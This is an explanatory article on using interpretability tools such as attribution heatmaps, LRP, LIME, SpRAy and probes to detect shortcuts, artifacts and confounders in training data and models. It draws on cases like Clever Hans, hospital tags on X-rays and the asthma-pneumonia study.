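# Finding data artifacts, confounders and outliers with explanation tools before a model is trained or deployed

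## Defects in data and the tools that can show them

A machine-learning model learns whatever patterns in its training examples predict the right answer. Some of these patterns are spurious, such as a link between a diagnosis and the stamp that one hospital prints on its X-rays. Most datasets also contain wrong labels, stray examples and gaps. Explanation tools, also called interpretability methods, help people find the parts of an input, internal features or training examples that a model's output depends on. Developers use them to look for defects in a dataset before training on it, and in a trained model before releasing it.

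The field's stock example of the problem is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and also seemed able to read, spell and keep track of the calendar. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks that September and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans experimentally. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, he got 89% right when he could still see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a little at the right count, which stopped it. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but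 stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

Hans was using what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, a decision rule that works on familiar cases by relying on a cue unrelated to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "Clever Hans behaviour" and "shortcut" as synonyms. Ordinary performances could not expose Hans's shortcut because the questioner knew the answer. Exposing it required trials in which the cue no longer indicated the right answer.

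Some checks failed to show that Hans relied on visual cues. The commission included a circus manager, who knew the signals that animal trainers use and saw none of them. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist on the commission, later admitted that he had half expected a nasal whisper and could not believe that a horse would see movements the circus manager had missed. Von Osten supplied blinders that were too small to block the view reliably. In about a third of the trials with these blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Anyone who counted those trials as "not seen" would have wrongly concluded that he needed no visual cue.

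### Five kinds of defect

An artifact is a feature that predicts the label but has no meaningful link to the task. It comes from the way people collected or labelled the data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites an image classifier that labelled pictures "horse" because of a copyright tag in the corner.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the input and the label, and so makes them correlate. Age is a confounder in chest X-rays because it affects both how the chest looks and how likely the patient is to be ill. Many machine-learning papers use the word loosely for any feature a model wrongly relies on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends reserving it for the common cause. This narrower use is better because a common cause and a stray mark need different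 fixes.

An outlier is an example far from the rest of the data. It may be a mistake, such as a foot filed among radiographs of hands, or valid, such as a hand with six fingers. A tool that measures only distance cannot separate these two cases. A label error is an example whose recorded label is wrong, such as a chest X-ray that shows fluid around the lungs but is labeled "no finding".

Class imbalance is a large difference in how many examples the classes have. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that 10,916 of 127,118 scans (9%) in a sample from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, are labelled "no finding". Group imbalance is a large difference in how many examples there are of each combination of class and another attribute, such as race, and it can be far more severe. The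 same sample has 40,545 scans of White patients with fluid around the lungs and 964 of Black patients with no finding.

Some defects fit two of these definitions. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays. The share of patients with pneumonia also differed between hospitals. The marker is an artifact, left by the people who took the X-ray. The hospital is a confounder because it determines the marker and, through the patients it admits, how common pneumonia is. Cropping out the marker would remove the artifact but might leave the confounder, because image sharpness or patient positioning can also reveal the hospital.

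More careful data collection does not solve every problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that sampling creates from those already present in the world. A photographer's signature that appears only on the photographs of waterbirds would be an example of the first kind. The second kind remains even in a perfectly representative set of photographs. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so a model could still classify the birds by their backgrounds. Whether that counts as a defect depends on the task. For somebody who wants to sort birds by habitat, the water is the relevant feature, not the beak. An explanation tool can show that a model uses the background, but a person who knows the subject has to decide whether it should.

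### The hospital tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand radiographs of children before puberty and trained models on the resulting dataset. The following example adapts their set-up, with invented counts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hand radiographs, and the task is to tell whether each hand belongs to a young child.

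| | With tag | Without tag | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Older patients | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |
| Share who are young children | 82% | 3% | 20% |

The chance that an image shows a young child is 20% overall, but 82% if the image contains a tag. A model that ignored the bones and answered "young child" whenever it found a tag, and "older" otherwise, would be right for 940 of 1,000 images. In a hospital with the same mix of patients but no tags, the model would answer "older" for every hand. It would still be right 80% of the time, but it would miss every young child.

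Ordinary training does not stop a model from relying on a shortcut, because it reduces the number of wrong answers regardless of how the model reaches the right ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists conditions that favour the shortcut: it is often easier to learn than the intended feature and can be less noisy. For example, a printed tag looks the same on every image, while bones mature at different rates in different children.

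### Correlated, decodable, relied on

People easily confuse three facts about the tag. The tag correlates with the label, as the table records, whether or not anyone trains a model. The tag may also be decodable from a trained model, meaning that someone could tell from the model's activations (the numbers its inner layers compute from an image) whether a tag was there. Finally, the model may rely on the tag, meaning that its output changes because of the tag, and this reliance is what makes a model fail when the tag disappears.

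A correlation can be useful for prediction but medically meaningless. Dartmouth Health describes a study, led by its own researchers, in which AI seemed to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer.

Decodability causes more confusion, because the test for it looks like a test of the model. The usual method is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. Glocker and colleagues showed that a successful probe is weak evidence that the network learned the property in training. They froze a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained a new final layer on top to predict the patient's race. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. The new layer reached 0.78 for White patients, 0.80 for Asian patients and 0.78 for Black patients.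 The same method reached 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78 on a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and 0.70, 0.75 and 0.67 on a network with random weights.

The probe was mostly detecting information already in the images, which almost any network passes along. Glocker and colleagues compare it to a diagnostic test that catches every real case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. Using other methods, they found no strong evidence that the disease model used race, but they did not rule it out. The model's output for fluid around the lungs showed some statistical association with Black patients, and they warn that their visual inspection could miss weak associations.

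Both language models and brains can hold information that they don't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. It adds that a failed probe is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too weak to find information that is there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

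To establish reliance on a feature, someone has to change the feature and watch the output, as Pfungst did when he stayed bent until the fourteenth tap. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance with a spurious score. For a tag and the class "young child", the score is calculated from untagged images that the model does not call "young child". It is the share of these that switch to "young child" when the tag is pasted on. If a model calls 770 of 780 untagged hands "older" and 700 of those switch, the score is 0.91. They treat a model that scores above 0.85 as relying on the signal, and accept one as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and class they test.

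The change can also be made inside the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment that split activations into separate features and deleted groups of them. Deleting features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe, or the same number chosen at random. The model therefore uses only some of the information a probe finds.

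### Before training and before deployment

Before training, only the data can be examined. If someone recorded the tags in a spreadsheet, counting them produces the table above without an explanation tool. Usually no one recorded them. One can then pass the images through a reader model, an already trained network whose activations describe each image, and look for differences between images that the label does not account for. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit based on this idea, which tests whether the activations still separate patients by sex, age or race after allowing for the diagnosis.

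Anything found at this stage is only a risk, because the model that could rely on it has not been trained yet. The reader model can also mislead. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels, which include many of the general-purpose networks people would choose as readers. If a reader's activations barely respond to the tag, the analysis will miss it even in a dataset full of tags.

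Once a model is trained, developers can test directly whether it relies on a defect before they deploy it, but the test data may contain the same defect. Developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test parts, which copies the defect into both. If 200 of the hand radiographs are held out, about 40 should show young children, 36 of them with the tag, and 160 should show older patients, 8 of them with the tag. The tag rule gets 188 right, or 94%, exactly as before. Only the other 12 images (4 untagged children and 8 tagged older patients) could expose it, and a model can fail on all 12 and still score 94%. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* describes the same pattern for text labels on medical images, where models get misleadingly high test results while the labels are present and fail badly elsewhere. Delzer and Bender add that with so few of these images,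 even choosing the better of two models becomes unreliable.

The standard advice is to test on data from another hospital, which helps if that hospital does not use the tag or uses it on different patients. But *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a shortcut can also hold in the outside data, so a model that relies on it can pass there too.

A skewed test set can also make a model appear biased when it is not. Glocker and colleagues set a threshold that gave a 20% false-positive rate overall for "no finding" on CheXpert, and found a rate of 23% among Black patients. When they resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease prevalence, the rate for Black patients fell to 20%, which showed that the gap had come from the make-up of the test set. Another gap remained after resampling, with the model detecting 72% of cases of fluid around the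 lungs in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients.

### The families of tool

Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to one output. If the model relies on the tag, the scores for a tagged hand should be concentrated on the tag.

Counterfactual explanations change an input as little as possible until the model's output flips. If removing only the tag from a radiograph changes the model's prediction to "older", that is strong evidence that the model relies on the tag.

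Concept-based explanations test a model's activations for a property, such as "has a hospital tag", that a person has named and usually illustrated with examples. They can cover properties with no fixed place in the image, such as blur, but only if someone thought to test for them.

Training-data attribution ranks training examples by their effect on a model's output or loss for a given input. If the model classifies a tagged older patient as "young child", the top-ranked examples may be mostly tagged children, or a few mislabeled images.

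Slice discovery groups examples by their activations and looks for groups where the model makes unusually many mistakes. In the hand data, it might find the untagged young children, but a person would still have to work out what those examples have in common.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of many. A person or another model can label most of these features in words. Developers don't have to list suspected defects in advance, and they can run the autoencoder on a reader model, so it is one of the few tools here that they can use before training a model of their own.

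## Artifacts: marks, words and backgrounds that give away the label

A hospital tag sits in one corner of a radiograph, so feature attribution, which scores every pixel, should expose a model that relies on it. People usually view these scores as a heatmap, with brighter colours for higher scores.

### How the scores come about

A made-up example shows how the main methods differ. Suppose a model scores hand radiographs from 0 to 1 for "young child". It adds 2 points for a tag and up to 1 point for immature bones, then caps the total at 1. A radiograph with a tag that gets half a point for its bones has a total of 2.5, so the model outputs 1.

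The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes very slightly. For this radiograph, the gradient is zero for both the tag and the bones, because 2.5 is so far above the cap that a slight change to either doesn't affect the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that gradients are near zero when a model is confident, which makes them hard to interpret.

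Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline, such as a blank image, and changing it step by step into the real one. The method averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies it by how much that input changed. In the example, the total reaches the cap 40% of the way along. The gradient for the tag is 2 until then and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.8. The tag changes from 0 to 1, so it scores 0.8. The bones have an average gradient of 0.4 and change by 0.5, so they score 0.2.

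Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Each unit in the network divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount unit i contributed to unit j. The rule repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The total relevance stays the same at each layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. In the example, the tag contributed 2 of the 2.5 points, or 80%, so it receives 0.8 and the bones receive 0.2.

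LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no access to the model's internals. It divides an image into patches, greys out random combinations of them and records the model's output for each altered image. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, giving more importance to altered images close to the original. In the example, there are only four combinations. The output is 1 with both features, 1 with the tag alone, 0.5 with the bones alone and 0 with neither. If all four count equally, the best fit gives the tag a weight of 0.75 and the bones a weight of 0.25.

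| Method | Tag | Bones |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LRP | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Removing the tag would lower the output from 1 to 0.5, and none of these numbers measures that drop. Attribution scores suggest what a model relies on, but they do not measure how much the output depends on it.

The scores also depend on choices that the user may not notice, such as the baseline or the colour used to cover a patch of the image. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) warns that altering an image can accidentally add features, which the explanation may then highlight even though they weren't in the original.

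Even a correct heatmap can look wrong, because a model can use the absence of a mark. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) consider images with a watermark at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. A model could recognise the second class by the missing watermark at the top, and a correct heatmap would then highlight that empty strip.

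### The husky and the horse

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students wrote down whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Before the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible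 cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same ten photographs twice. The students also never saw a good classifier, so it is unclear whether explanations would have lowered their trust in one.

*LIMEtree* (2020) gives a different reason to doubt what the famous husky picture shows about snow. Some versions of LIME replace a patch with its average colour. A patch of snow then becomes off-white and still looks like snow, so the output may hardly change and the explanation may understate how much the snow matters. This is a good reason to distrust individual LIME pictures, but a weaker reason to doubt that this classifier used snow, because Ribeiro and colleagues had built it to do so and had checked it on the 60 further photographs.

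Ribeiro and colleagues' text example is more persuasive because nobody had planted the artifact. They trained a classifier to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a popular collection of messages from online discussion groups. It got 94% of held-out messages right, but LIME's explanations highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test messages, so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

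The copyright-tag horse also comes from a public dataset, the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that classifies an image from statistics about small patches of it. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images of a class above the rest) of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

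The LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The tagged photographs came from the same horse-themed website, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output was virtually unchanged. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

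Backgrounds misled the same classifier. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and misclassified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. To measure reliance on backgrounds across many photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes annotators had drawn around each object. They divided the average relevance of pixels outside the box by the average inside it, counting only pixels with positive relevance. The ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes. This check is easy to run, but it needs the boxes and would miss a tag inside one.

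### Clustering the heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is slow. They also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups.

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.
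3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Spectral clustering does this by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each completely separate group adds an eigenvalue of zero, and each nearly separate group adds one close to zero. A sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues therefore indicates how many groups there are.
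4. Look at examples from each group, especially small or odd ones, and decide whether the model has a good reason to highlight what it does.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. The heatmaps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. The other two groups highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves or the network's heatmaps did not reveal these groups, so they reflected how the Fisher vector classifier worked and not just which photographs looked alike.

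SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the network, which had seemed the more sensible of the two models. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane images, the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the kind of padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

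Clustering heatmaps can reveal artifacts that someone checking individual heatmaps would miss, partly because many artifacts appear in only some of the images. If a tag appears in a fifth of the images, a random sample of ten heatmaps will include no tagged images about 11% of the time. If it appears in 2%, a sample of 50 will include none about 36% of the time. But in a class of 1,000 images, the rarer tag would produce 20 similar heatmaps, which could form their own cluster.

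Comparing many heatmaps also helps to separate patterns from noise. A faint bright strip along the edge of one heatmap could be noise, but the same strip in the heatmaps of dozens of aeroplane images needs an explanation. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) criticises papers on detecting AI-made images for showing only a few heatmaps. A reader cannot tell from so few whether a heatmap is informative or merely follows a general spatial pattern, such as highlighting the centre.

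The two separate groups for one copyright tag point to a weakness in SpRAy. It compares heatmaps by position, so a mark whose position varies between images could be scattered over many groups and go unnoticed. Delzer and Bender, who used SpRAy to identify which images contained a misleading feature, report that it worked poorly when the features were complex or some groups were very small. If a shortcut appears in every image of a class, SpRAy may also find no odd group, but a handful of heatmaps may be enough to notice the shortcut.

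### Words that give away the answer

Position is even less useful for text, because the same word can appear anywhere. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, solved this by representing each text as a list of numbers, with one place for each word in the vocabulary. They filled in the scores of the five words that mattered most to the model and set the rest to zero. They could then cluster the lists as SpRAy clusters heatmaps.

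They tried this on IMDB film reviews, with a classifier based on the language model BERT. They took 2,500 reviews that the classifier had labelled negative and sorted them into five clusters. The top terms in four clusters were mostly words such as "terrible" and "boring". The top terms in the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because its reviews contained ratings such as "3 out of 10", which give away the label. The ratings are an artifact only if the model is supposed to judge the reviewer's opinion from the prose, rather than from anything in the review.

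In the number cluster, 98% of reviews contained a rating, and the cluster held half of the sample's 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the other half had at most one digit among their five top words, so the attribution method had given their ratings little weight. When the texts were clustered without attribution scores, only 16% of reviews in the best cluster from any baseline contained a rating. One baseline used the statistical association between words and predicted classes, and it failed because a digit such as "3" appears in both positive and negative reviews.

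The same approach exposed a flaw in a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. One tight cluster consisted of software-generated comments that began with "redirect talk:" followed by a page title. They made up more than 1% of the test set. The phrase apparently pushed the classifier strongly towards the non-toxic label. A model learns little about toxic language from such comments, and they inflate its test score.

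Ebert and colleagues note that their lists ignore word order and so cannot reveal artifacts that depend on it. The lists also miss artifacts involving text length or word position.

Highlighting words in the input can also miss patterns that become visible only in the training examples. To address this, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, first ranked the training examples by their effect on one prediction, using either similarity or an approximation related to influence functions. They then highlighted the words in the top-ranked examples that were most responsible for that effect.

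One of their tests shows why this can help. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, and models often predict that it does because the sentences share words. In the test examples, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, so highlighting words there could not reveal that the overlap mattered. In the training examples, only some words were shared. Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted how often the top word in the training examples was a shared one. The rate was 17% when words were picked at random, 32% when the training examples were ranked without highlighting words, and between 38% and 81% with the combined methods.

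They also tested 100 IMDB reviews that all contained ratings, and counted how often a number appeared among the five top words.

| Method | Reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Ranking training examples only | 0% |
| Input gradient only | 64% |
| Integrated gradients only | 78% |
| Combined methods | 48% to 99%, depending on the version |

A developer who did not know about the ratings would have had no way to pick the version that achieved 99%. That figure is also a poor measure of how many predictions depended on the rating. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed each rating to the opposite extreme, the model's answer changed for only 38% of the reviews.

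It is unclear which basic attribution method to use on these reviews. Integrated gradients beat plain gradients in this table, but Ebert and colleagues found that integrated gradients did poorly at grouping the reviews with ratings. Both teams used BERT classifiers but measured success differently, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a method that worked in one test is not a safe choice for the next.

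Pezeshkpour and colleagues found artifacts that nobody had reported. Punctuation affected a classifier for offensive tweets. Hiding an "@" changed 10.5% of its predictions and hiding an exclamation mark changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. In a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the training examples that influenced wrong answers often had the same form as the test question, such as "is X the same as Y?" When the researchers reworded such questions to "is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer, the model reversed only 23% of them.

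The researchers also tested whether the tools helped people. Nine graduate students looked for artifacts planted in film reviews, such as particular adjectives or first names. For each tool, a student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could also try out new inputs. They found an average of 47% of the artifacts with the combined method, 32% with highlighted words alone and 4% with ranked training examples alone. Most gave up early with the ranked examples. The sample is small, but the 47% is still sobering because these students had experience with similar models and knew that there was something to find.

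The combined method also needs test examples that the model gets wrong because of the artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call finding such examples the biggest challenge. The artifacts in their two tests were known, so they could choose examples that contained them.

### Laughter in the applause

A heatmap for sound marks moments in a recording, and a person would have to listen to each one. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used other AI models to do the listening. They divided each clip into pieces a tenth of a second long, silenced different combinations of pieces and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They used these changes to estimate the importance of each moment, then silenced all but the top 10%. Six audio-language models described what remained. For each class, a language model then condensed the descriptions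 of 30 clips into five recurring sounds. The researchers kept a sound if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio-language models.

To test the method, the researchers built datasets with known shortcuts. In one, every applause clip also contained laughter, and none of the clips of dogs, birds, cars or liquids did. The classifier trained on it scored 0.94 at recognising applause when the test clips contained laughter and 0.87 when they did not. The method listed "laughter" ahead of "applause", and five of the six audio models agreed on "laughter". When the researchers trained a classifier on applause clips without laughter, the method no longer listed "laughter".

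They built four more datasets in the same way. Classifiers learned to use male speech to recognise cars, female speech to recognise liquids and wind to recognise birds. The method clearly identified both kinds of speech, but described the wind only as "continuous sound". One audio model had correctly identified the wind, but its answer was discarded because the method required three votes. In the remaining dataset, every dog clip contained a clock. The classifier did no better when the clock was present, and the method rightly did not list it.

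Bolaños and colleagues count no false alarms for the shortcuts they planted, but their method also listed "beep" and "explosion" for the applause classifier trained without laughter. They attribute "explosion" to the audio models mislabeling applause, and "beep" to music that the silencing had cut off abruptly. A developer who did not know the right answer would have had to investigate both. The planted shortcuts were also unusually strong, since the extra sound was in every clip of one class and in no other clips.

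### Artifacts with no location

Some artifacts affect the whole input, so a heatmap has no particular region to highlight. For example, one hospital's scanner may produce slightly blurred images, or one camera may give every photograph a yellow cast. When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that greying out patches of an image cannot explain why a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

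Zhou and colleagues planted blur, brightness changes, colour shifts, noise and watermarks in parts of bird photographs, and scrambled the labels so that only the artifact predicted them. Any model with near-perfect accuracy had to be using the altered area, so a good heatmap should have put nearly 100% of its total score there. They trained 100 models and tested five attribution methods on the 70 that were more than 95% accurate. None of the methods consistently came close to 100%. The best was SHAP, which uses game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the parts of an image. On average, it put 69% of the score on altered areas that covered 40% of the image.

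A heatmap of random scores would have put 40% of its total score in the altered area, so SHAP did better than chance. But if the blur covers the whole photograph, every heatmap, even a random one, puts all of its score in the altered area. The location of the bright pixels then gives no information about the artifact.

The same difficulty arises whenever two properties occupy the same pixels. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compared heatmaps for two face classifiers, one for big noses and one for pointy noses. Three attribution methods highlighted the nose for both, although the two classifiers tended to respond in opposite ways. The heatmaps showed which region the classifiers used, but not which property of it they were responding to. A bright patch in a heatmap of a lung could likewise mean that the model used signs of disease or the grain of one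 scanner's images.

Heatmaps may even draw attention away from such artifacts. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps mentioned legs and tails more often as reasons for a classifier's answer, while people without heatmaps mentioned the background and colour more often. The study recommends showing measures of the whole image, such as contrast and brightness, alongside the heatmap. Such measures are probably the better place to start when blur or a colour cast is suspected, because anyone can compute sharpness or average colour for every image and compare the classes, though they have to suspect the right property first.

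Other remedies change the attribution method. *Attribution in Scale and Space* proposes a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred copy of the image instead of a blank one. Its scores indicate both the position and the scale of the details that mattered. This could help with blur, which removes fine detail.

Delzer and Bender recommend running SpRAy on relevance scores from deeper layers of the network, where colour and texture are more likely to activate different units even if they overlap in the image. They also show that clustering can separate two properties that share the same pixels. They coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red and left all other digits white, and SpRAy sorted the zeros into two clusters, one where the model relied on colour and one where it relied on shape. Red digits are easy to spot side by side, but if the artifact were a subtle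 colour cast, a person would have to work out what the images in a cluster had in common. Scores from deep layers offer little help with this because people can't view them as a meaningful picture.

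## Confounders: site, scanner, sex and treatment

Blur or a colour cast often has a cause outside the image, such as the scanner or the hospital that owns it. If the hospital also affects how likely the patient is to be ill, it is a confounder. The arrows below run from causes to effects.

```
Artifact:    young child → pasted tag → image

Confounder:  pneumonia ← hospital → scanner, markers, positioning → image
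```

Erasing the hospital's tag removes that artifact, but other traces of the hospital can remain throughout the image. A confounder can also be a real predictor, because patients at one hospital may be more likely to have pneumonia, although a statistically correct prediction can still be unsafe to act on.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same records had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers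 decided against the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could check what else it had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model. It gives each variable its own score and adds up the scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the risk of death, β is a constant, and each f is a curve that the model learns for one variable, such as age. The model also had some terms for pairs of variables. Anyone can plot and read the terms, and the one for asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor could delete or correct that term without changing the others. Removing asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because the model might learn the same pattern from variables that correlate with asthma.

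Asthma leads to intensive care, which improves survival. Intensive care is not strictly a confounder, because it does not cause asthma, but it still makes the prediction unsafe. Using the model to send asthma patients home would deprive them of the care that kept earlier patients alive. Testing the model on more hospital records would not expose the problem, since asthma patients survive more often in those records too. The readable model made the pattern visible, but recognising the danger required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

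Treatment can mislead image models too. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is visible in many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" in a large public collection. A model could learn to detect the tube, and would then miss new emergency patients who had no tube yet. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model might also do well at other hospitals, because they also treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes.

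### Recognising the hospital

For their main experiments, Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, but its labels were also broader, counting pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

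The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then tested it on new X-rays.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Oddly, the network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. The pneumonia rates imply that in nearly three-quarters of such pairs in the combined data, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

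They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image were especially informative, but cropping them out would not have removed every clue. Of the 49 regions in the network's last map of the image, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. This count may exaggerate how widely the clues are spread, because values so deep in a network also draw on neighbouring parts of the image. Still, a heatmap for this network would highlight much of the chest, and a person could easily mistake that for attention to the lungs.

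A network may be able to recognise the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does use it, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals in five different ways, keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
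|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, the network seemed to perform better but did worse on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays had a pneumonia label, but all five rows fit the pattern. This is good evidence that the network relied on differences between hospitals, because the researchers changed little besides the link between hospital and disease.

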